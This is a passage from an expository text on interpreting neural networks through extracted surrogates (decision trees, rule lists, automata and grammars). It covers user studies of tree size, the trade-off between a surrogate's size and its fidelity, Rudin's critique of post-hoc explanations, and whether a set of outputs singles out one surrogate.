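Several experiments found that people perform worse as models get larger. In the largest experiment, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 participants work out a model's output for a given input and then say how the model would respond to a small change in that input. Participants were less accurate when the model took more operations to run. For a tree, the number of operations depends mainly on the length of the path the input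 follows, so a large balanced tree would count as easy by this measure.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote decision sets by hand and varied them systematically. The rules recommended recipes or medicines to imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make it wrong. The same kinds of complexity made all three tasks harder.

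An earlier version of this work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reports that each extra line in a rule set added about 3.8 seconds to an answer in one setting and 3.3 seconds in the other. Participants also became less satisfied with longer rule sets, but their accuracy dropped only slightly, apparently because they took more time.

An experiment with house prices gave a similar result. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) varied the number of features in a model and whether participants could see how it worked. According to Lage and colleagues, people predicted the model's outputs less accurately when the explanation was longer or the model was hidden, even after seeing many examples.

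None of this points to a particular size at which people suddenly fail. In the study by Piltaver and colleagues, participants' average difficulty ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, where 1 means a perfect straight line. If difficulty had jumped once, halfway through a range of evenly spread sizes, the correlation would have been only about 0.87. The trees fell on both sides of seven parts, so the ratings also give little sign of a break there, which one might expect because the psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Readers don't have to keep a whole diagram in their heads, because it stays on the screen.

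Researchers have found no break at the tree sizes they have tested, but those tests would have missed a threshold at 50 or 200 leaves. Even the hardest tree they tested had an average rating below "difficult to comprehend".

Smaller models may not always be easier to understand. Piltaver and colleagues cite a 2011 survey of 50 students by Allahyari and Lavesson as evidence that complexity makes models harder to understand, while Lage and colleagues cite the same survey as evidence that larger models are sometimes easier. Both can be true, because a few extra parts may bring a model closer to what readers already know. In an extreme case, the 1,314 states of the Space Invaders machine that Danesh and colleagues simplified were easier to explain than the 30 states of the minimal machine.

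### Which measure of size predicts difficulty?

The length of the path is the best guide for someone tracing a single input. For judging a whole tree, the number of leaves was the best guide. It had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings, compared with 0.88 for the number of nodes, 0.57 for depth and 0.17 for the number of branches at each split.

The correlations for leaves and nodes differ only because some trees have splits of three or four branches. If every split were two-way, both measures would rank the trees in the same order and have equal correlations. The ratings covered only 11 trees, so the correlations are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.88 runs from about 0.59 to 0.97.

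Piltaver and colleagues propose two new measures that take account of how a tree is used. One adds up the depths of all the leaves and reached only 0.74. The other adds up the number of branches at every split on the way to each leaf and reached 0.90, or 0.94 when leaves that cover more cases counted for more. They conclude that a tree should put the most common and most important cases near the top. A refinement loop that patches a tree tends to do this as a side effect, because it places late repairs for rare inputs at the bottom. In the loan example, isolating the small refused group left most applicants almost as easy to trace as before but made the whole tree harder to take in.

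The number of rules or leaves also doesn't reflect how many new concepts a reader has to learn. Lage and colleagues found that newly defined concepts, such as a name for a combination of symptoms, made rules harder to use than repeated conditions did. If this carries over to automata, adding states would make them especially hard to read, because each state is a new concept whose meaning the reader has to work out. By contrast, a tree that has grown through repairs often repeats the same few features with different thresholds.

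### Faithful surrogates are mostly larger than anything tested

The largest trees in these experiments had 11 leaves in one study and 16 in the other. Many of the surrogates described so far are much larger. VIPER's best Pong tree had 769 nodes, the exact rules for the sheepdog's driving task numbered 282, and the JSON network's automaton had 441 states. The seven-node trees that exposed a faulty feature in a cancer model are well within the tested range.

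Extending the reading times to larger surrogates gives only a rough estimate. At 3.3 to 3.8 seconds a line, answering one question with the 553-rule list that Lal and Mithal extracted for the adult income data would take 30 to 35 minutes. With their exact list of 12,802 rules, it would take about 12 to 13 hours. Nobody would do this by hand, because a computer can find the matching rule at once. A computer can also search for the smallest change that alters an output. But it can't so easily give a person an overall understanding of thousands of rules, and people made the most errors on that task even with small trees.

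The participants and materials also limit the conclusions. Most of the groups whose background is known were students or data-mining researchers, who knew how to read a model but had no stake in the decision. An auditor or a loan officer would know more about the subject and perhaps less about trees. The topics were also either completely familiar, like the animals, or invented, like the aliens. A surrogate that reproduces a network's exceptions often contradicts what its readers know, as with email addresses that have no @, and readers may then answer from their own knowledge instead of the surrogate.

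People can also read a surrogate correctly and still be wrong about the model it approximates. For four of their diabetes questions, Bastani and colleagues checked the correct answers from each surrogate against what the forest does. All four answers from the tree were right, but only three of the four from the rule list were.

### Does a better display help?

Piltaver and colleagues also showed their participants pairs of trees and asked which was easier to understand. The scale ran from −3 to 3, and here a positive number means a preference for the second version:

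| First version | Second version | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Colored diagram | 2.31 |
| 10 leaves | 4 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningless names | Meaningful names | 1.54 |
| Plain diagram | Colored diagram | 1.1 |
| Branches in random order | Shorter branches on the left | 0.56 |

Replacing text with a diagram mattered more to participants than cutting the tree from ten leaves to four. But these are opinions, each based on a single question. Participants had also used the colored style throughout the survey, which probably made them favor it. The result for names is a problem for surrogates of networks that read pixels or raw bytes, because a reader learns little from "pixel 212 is dark".

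Naming a recurring combination of conditions shortens the rules but can make them slower to use. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, participants took about 12 to 15 seconds longer when a combination had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time, and they were less satisfied. Accuracy may have improved slightly as the number of new concepts grew. The paper also mentions an experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognized sometimes made predictions faster, so a familiar name such as "high debt" could help even where an invented one slows people down.

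Another approach is to let readers choose how much of the tree to see. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) presents a tool that shows a surrogate tree next to a table with one row per leaf and one column per feature. Clicking a node collapses everything below it into a single leaf, and the tool recalculates the fidelity. For a neural network trained on credit risk data, a tree with 101 nodes had a fidelity of 94.2% and one with 203 nodes had 97.7%. Reaching 100% took 325 nodes. Users can also set the fidelity with a slider, and the tool cuts the tree to match.

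Five data science and computer science students with long experience in machine learning tried the tool. They answered every practice question on a small flower dataset correctly, then explored the credit risk data freely. Two of them spent almost an hour on the credit risk data and drew many conclusions about how its features affected the classification. Di Castro and Bertini had no comparison group and did not vary the size of the tree, so the test shows that experts can work with such a display, but not that the display makes a large tree as easy to use as a small one. Collapsing nodes, like pruning, hides the exceptions that the extra nodes describe.

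Local surrogates can avoid most of this growth. *LIMETREE* (2025) fits a single regression tree to the network's scores for several classes around one input, so a reader who wants to know why an image got one label instead of another doesn't have to compare separate explanations that may conflict. The tree can help readers predict and change the output for that input, but it doesn't describe how the network behaves elsewhere.

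## Does a large, faithful surrogate still explain the network?

Lal and Mithal's exact rule list for the adult income data gives the network's output for every possible input, but it has 12,802 rules, far more than any user study has tested. Whether such a surrogate only replaces one unreadable model with another depends on what people need it for and whether its rules can be described more briefly.

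### Is a large tree easier to read than a network?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that no type of model is readable by nature. By his strictest definition, a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. By this standard, a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

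Some of the exact surrogates support Lipton's argument. The exact rules for the sheepdog's collecting task, for instance, contain more than a hundred times as many numbers as the network. But Lipton also points out that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from its root to a leaf, so the work needed for one prediction should be measured separately. Checking the nine conditions of one sheepdog rule takes about 36 multiplications, compared with 65 to compute the network's output, provided that the reader knows which rule applies.

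For larger networks, the surrogate can be smaller than the network and need less computation per symbol. The counting network, an LSTM with two layers of 100 units, has more than 130,000 weights, while its 118-state automaton has 3,658 transitions. Reading one more symbol with the automaton takes a single look-up instead of over 100,000 multiplications. The automaton is still too large to understand as a whole, but it is much easier to follow than the network.

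Lipton describes another kind of transparency, in which every part of a model has an intuitive meaning. A tree keeps this property as it grows, as long as its features mean something to the reader. The test "debt above 40" is as clear on the twentieth level as on the first. The weighted sums in the sheepdog rules lack this property, as do the 118 states of the counting automaton, because nobody knows what most of them stand for.

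### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "Explanations must be wrong". She argues that a surrogate that copied a network perfectly would equal the network, so one would need only the surrogate, while an imperfect copy misrepresents the network for some inputs.

The first half of this argument depends on what "equal" means, because two models can give the same output for every input and still differ greatly in how hard they are to understand. Van Rossem and Saxe's network for recognizing words with an odd number of 1s was right about words of any length they tested. An automaton with two states is also right about these words, and a reader can learn it in a minute. Rudin would say that the network was interpretable in this case, but its weights didn't show this, and people could only find out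 by extracting the automaton.

Rudin is still right that someone with a small exact surrogate can use it in place of the network. She would go further and build a readable model from the start. She reports that a list of three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts. When a readable model does equally well, a new system needs no surrogate, but an auditor examining decisions a network has already made doesn't have this option.

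In the second half of the argument, Rudin writes that if a surrogate agrees with a network 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanations nor the network. This is too pessimistic about outputs, because anyone who can run the network can check whether the two models agree on a given input. They can also measure fidelity in each leaf. The three-leaf loan tree has an overall fidelity of 97%, but its fidelity is 90% in the leaf for incomes of at most 30 and 100% in the other two.

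However, the figure of 90% or 97% can overstate how well the tree explains the network. Suppose both refuse an applicant with an income of 25 and a debt of 20. A reader of the tree would conclude that paying off debt can't help, because the tree refuses everyone with an income of at most 30. But the network would approve the same applicant with a debt of 5. If incomes and debts are evenly spread, 27% of all applicants are in this position, nine times as many as the 3% on whom the two models disagree.

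A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using the wrong features. In 2016 ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

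The loan example shows how this can happen and how to detect it. Suppose a network refuses everyone with an income of at most 30, who make up 30% of applicants, and ignores where people live. If 95% of these applicants but only 5% of the others live in district A, the rule "refuse anyone from district A" has a fidelity of 95%. If we instead draw incomes and districts independently, the fidelity falls to 57%. A refinement loop that tests these made-up applicants would soon find counterexamples, whereas one that tests only real applicants might take much longer. Unrealistic inputs are therefore better at exposing rules based on features that the network doesn't use, although they give a worse estimate of fidelity in practice.

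Rudin adds that a surrogate leaves people with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. The counting network is a good example, since more than half of the later repairs corrected errors that the loop had introduced.

### Questions a computer can answer

People can use a large surrogate without reading all of it. A program can compute the share of ten-symbol words that the 118-state automaton accepts by counting the words that lead to each state and updating these counts for each added symbol. This takes about 37,000 additions, while testing the network on every such word would take about 800 trillion runs.

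The result describes the automaton, though. If the two models agree on 99.9% of ten-symbol words, the shares of words they accept can differ by up to 0.1 percentage points. Only about four in a million of these words satisfy the rule the network was trained on, so the possible error is 250 times the expected share. Counting with a surrogate therefore helps little with rare events.

Searching works better, because each result can be checked against the network. A program can compare the 118-state automaton with the intended seven-state one by tracking which pair of states a word leads to. There are at most 118 × 7 = 826 pairs, so the program can quickly find the shortest word on which the automata differ, or list all such words up to a given length. Running the network once on each word then shows whether it also differs from the intended automaton there.

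A proof about a surrogate applies to the original network only where the two are known to be equivalent, as when a SAT solver checks that a decision diagram matches the network over a region. Bastani and colleagues proved that a small tree never loses at simplified Pong, but their proof applies to the system when the tree controls it, not when the original network does.

A person can also use a large surrogate one part at a time, checking the leaf that concerns them without relying on an average over the whole tree. They can draw random inputs that meet the leaf's tests and run the network on them. If the network's output matches the leaf's prediction for 299 such inputs in a row, fidelity within that leaf is at least 99% with 95% confidence.

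### What the number of states proves

Weiss and colleagues treat the size of an extracted automaton as a finding, since real inputs to the network justify every state. This matters most when the network makes no mistakes on ordinary tests. They cite work by Gorman and Sproat, who trained a network on 22 million examples to imitate a finite-state machine that normalizes numbers. The network made no mistakes on another 2.2 million examples but made a few on a final set of 240,000.

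The single word aca11 is enough to refute the seven-state rule for the counting network. The search found five words that the network wrongly accepts. These words have 28 different beginnings, counting the empty word, and each beginning needs at most one state in addition to the rule's seven. If the five words were the only exceptions, an automaton with at most 35 states would match the network exactly. But any exact automaton needs at least 118 states, so the network must have other exceptions that the search did not list.

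The same reasoning gives a minimum number of exceptions without requiring anyone to interpret the states. If no exception has more than six symbols, k exceptions have at most 6k + 1 different beginnings, so the exact automaton has at most 7 + 6k + 1 states. It has 118, so k must be at least 19.

A tree's size doesn't usually show how large a tree has to be, because most tree algorithms don't guarantee the smallest tree. With L*, the number of states does show how large an automaton has to be, but not whether the states follow a pattern that someone could describe in a line or two.

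### Replacing the automata by the rule that generates them

When L* runs on a network trained on balanced parentheses, each new automaton handles one more level of nesting. In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yellin and Weiss (2021) use the whole series of automata to find the rule that turns each into the next. They then convert that rule into a context-free grammar, a set of replacement rules that can apply to their own results.

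Their simplest example is the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. As with balanced brackets, no finite automaton can recognize it. The series begins like this, leaving out the state for words that have already failed:

| Automaton | Words it accepts | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab | 3 |
| 2 | ab, aabb | 5 |
| 3 | ab, aabb, aaabbb | 7 |

In the first automaton, a leads from the start to a middle state, and b leads from there to the end. The second automaton adds a detour from the middle state through another "ab", after which one more b leads to the end. The third automaton inserts another "ab" in the middle of that one.

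To find this rule, the algorithm walks through two successive automata in parallel and marks the states that occur in both. The remaining states belong to the new piece. The state where the new piece attaches divides an older piece into a left and a right part, and the algorithm records the inserted piece and the two parts around it. Here both steps give the same rule: "between the a and the b of an ab, insert another ab".

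The conversion to a grammar is direct. A rule that inserts a piece between two parts becomes a replacement rule with the left part, the inserted piece and the right part in that order. If Z stands for any valid word, the grammar is:

- Z → ab
- Z → aZb

Applying the second rule twice gives aZb and then aaZbb, and replacing the remaining Z with ab gives aaabbb. An automaton that handles up to 50 a's needs 101 states, again not counting the state for failed words, whereas the two lines of the grammar cover all the same words.

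Brackets need one more kind of rule, because a word such as (()()) has pieces side by side as well as nested. To handle these, the algorithm inserts a loop that can repeat any number of times. Yellin and Weiss prove that if rules of these kinds produced the series, and none is superfluous, the algorithm recovers exactly those rules.

The conversion doesn't always produce the shortest grammar. For two kinds of brackets, it gives 12 replacement rules where four are enough, though the extra rules can often be removed afterwards.

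#### Noise, and how many languages they recovered

The automata from a real network seldom follow such rules exactly. Some contain wrong pieces because the network made a mistake or because L* generalized wrongly from short words. Yellin and Weiss noticed that wrong pieces rarely repeat, so they ignore any piece added only once in the series. Their results were much worse without this threshold, and a higher one often removed correct pieces.

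L* can also add several pieces in one step. The algorithm that infers the rules separates these pieces if they are attached in different places, and it can handle one common case in which they depend on each other. It works out the starting rules last, from the final automaton, because the earliest automata in a series are often completely wrong when L* has processed only very short words.

Yellin and Weiss tested the method on 15 languages. For each, they trained an LSTM with two layers of ten units to predict the next symbol, using only valid words. They counted a word as accepted if the network gave each of its symbols, and its ending, at least a set threshold probability. Extraction with L* could take up to 1,000 seconds.

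| Type of language | Languages | Correct grammar | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like aⁿbⁿ, with longer or varying parts | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Nested brackets | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Variations on brackets | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

For aⁿbⁿ, L* proposed 18 automata, and the algorithm found the piece "ab" 16 times. Three of the four failures came from languages in which a part could take two forms, such as "ab" or "cd". L* often added the two forms in separate steps, and the algorithm couldn't combine them into one rule. In one of these languages, a single long counterexample also added almost 30 states at once. In the fourth failure, the automata required a d between every pair of brackets, although the language didn't, and the grammar kept this requirement. The partly correct grammar had a wrong rule because one faulty piece appeared twice, which was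 enough to pass the threshold.

Yellin and Weiss judged the grammars by hand against the languages they had used for training, not against the networks. They want the grammar to go beyond the network, since recurrent networks become less accurate on words with deeper nesting than they saw in training. For someone who wants to copy the network, the grammar is an idealization, because it accepts aⁿbⁿ for every n while the network may fail beyond some n. Adding one number to the description, the largest n the network still gets right, makes it faithful again.

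### Exceptions have no rule to recover

The method works because the growth is repetitive. With the counting network, L* added states to handle scattered short words ending in 11. If each word adds a different piece, every piece occurs only once and the threshold removes it. The grammar would then at best describe the intended rule and omit all the words that make the automaton large.

No method is guaranteed to find a short description, because one may not exist. For example, 26³ = 17,576 words consist of three letters followed by 11. There are 2^17,576 ways to divide these words into accepted and rejected, and most have no description much shorter than a table with 17,576 yes/no entries. If the network follows no pattern in the words it accepts, a grammar, tree or any other surrogate that matches it will probably be about as long as that table. By contrast, the automata for aⁿbⁿ differ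 only in the largest n they handle, so a single number distinguishes them.

The counting network's exceptions may have some pattern. Perhaps only certain first letters matter, in which case 26 entries would be enough. L* can't discover such a pattern from 13 counterexamples, but running the network on all 17,576 words would show it.

### Keeping the small surrogate and listing the exceptions

When the exceptions have no pattern, one can keep the small surrogate and list the known disagreements next to it. For the counting network, these are the seven-state automaton and the five words aca11, blw11, drxr11, elrs11 and pgl11. The combined surrogate gives the network's output for a listed word and the automaton's output for any other. It is at least as faithful as the automaton alone, because each listed word corrects an error and changes nothing else.

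The automaton describes the network's usual behavior. It encodes the intended rule, and the network made no mistakes on 2,000 test words, so with 95% confidence the two disagree on at most 0.15% of words drawn in the same way. The 20,000 training words can't be used for this estimate, because the network learned from them. Even fidelity this high doesn't guarantee the network's output on any particular word, and the estimate doesn't apply to words chosen in another way, such as short words ending in 11.

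The network's output on each listed word is certain, because someone has run the network on it. But the list isn't a random sample. The search looks for disagreements with the latest automaton and happens to find short ones first, so the length of the list doesn't show how common exceptions are. The presence of aca11 on the list also doesn't show that the network accepts acb11.

A better entry would cover the whole group, for example "the network wrongly accepts some words made of three letters followed by 11", and give the exact share, found by running the network on all 17,576 such words. Readers would then know where to be careful, though they would still have to run the network to get its output for a particular word.

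The same format works for trees. Isolating the small refused group took four extra leaves in the loan tree, but a note below the tree can describe the group in one line and keep the tree as easy to read as before. The format stops being useful when there are hundreds of notes, because they become as hard to read as a large tree. It also doesn't suit growth that reflects real structure, like the narrow rules in the chess problem, which belong in the surrogate itself.

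### Do the outputs single out one surrogate?

Readers of a surrogate often assume that it is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) questions this for explanations of neural networks in general. It treats every explanation as a surrogate, and describes the task of finding one by three choices:

- the questions that the surrogate has to answer, and how often each one comes up
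- the kinds of surrogate allowed
- the measure of error for a wrong answer

The best surrogate is the one with the lowest average error. The paper calls the task identifiable if only one allowed surrogate has that error, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as the names of states.

Fidelity fits this scheme. Each question asks for the network's output on one input, and the average error is the share of mismatches.

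If a finite automaton matches the network on every word, there is only one smallest such automaton, and L* extracts it if the search for counterexamples never misses one. If extraction stops early, many automata fit the words tested so far.

Trees can be ambiguous even when they are exact. Suppose a network approves applicants with an income above 30 and a debt of at most 40. Two trees with three leaves each, one testing income first and the other debt first, give the same output for every applicant, so no amount of data about outputs can favor one of them. Someone could prefer the tree with the shorter average path. For the usual evenly spread applicants, the tree that tests income first averages 1.7 tests per applicant, compared with 1.8 for the other. But this difference reflects the applicants, not the network, and the tree that tests debt first could have the shorter average path for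 a lender with fewer low-income applicants. The feature at the top of a tree is therefore weak evidence of what matters most to the network.

Allowing some disagreement increases the ambiguity, since many trees may then fit equally well. This helps explain why Bastani and colleagues' diabetes trees differed from one extraction to the next. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. One could extract many trees and report the tests that most of them share, as Bastani and colleagues did when a faulty feature appeared in all ten of their trees.

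More questions can reduce the ambiguity. The paper shows that if some allowed surrogate answers every question correctly, adding questions can never increase the number of surrogates that do. Each counterexample in a refinement loop likewise rules out surrogates that fitted everything before it. Limiting the allowed surrogates, for instance to trees with at most 16 leaves, also leaves fewer candidates, but the limit is an assumption and should be reported as one.

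The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found activity related to human emotions in a dead salmon. To guard against similar errors, the paper recommends also applying an interpretation method to networks with random weights. In one experiment, simple classifiers were trained to predict whether a film review was positive from the internal vectors of BERT, a language model. They did better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on the vectors of 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

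For surrogates, comparing trained and untrained networks tests only whether a tree's size is due to training. An untrained network also has outputs, so a tree that copies them isn't a false discovery. But if untrained networks of the same design also need trees with hundreds of leaves, we can't attribute the tree's size to what the network learned.

### Same outputs, different computation

Even a surrogate that matches every output may work differently from the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny system. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals X. Suppose we describe the system by the units that do the work, treating any other unit as if it were always 0:

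| Description | Right for every input | Right when someone forces A to 1 | Right when someone forces B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | yes | yes | no |
| Only B | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |

Both one-unit descriptions match every output and are smaller than the true one. Choosing the smallest surrogate, though sensible for readability, would therefore give a wrong account of the mechanism. It also wouldn't settle which of the two descriptions to choose, since the units are interchangeable. Only tests that change the system's internals show that both units matter.

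Whether this is a problem depends on how people use the surrogate. Someone who wants to predict the output for a given X can use any of the three descriptions. An engineer who believed that only A copied the input might switch A off to change the system's behavior, but the behavior would stay the same because B also copies the input.

Surrogates extracted from outputs alone have the same limit, however large and faithful they are. For example, a two-state automaton can reproduce the outputs of van Rossem and Saxe's network, but the network had different hidden vectors for many words that the automaton treats alike. Tests inside a real network are also harder to design than those in the example with A and B. A backup may take over only for some inputs, so researchers may not know in advance which parts to change to tell two explanations apart.
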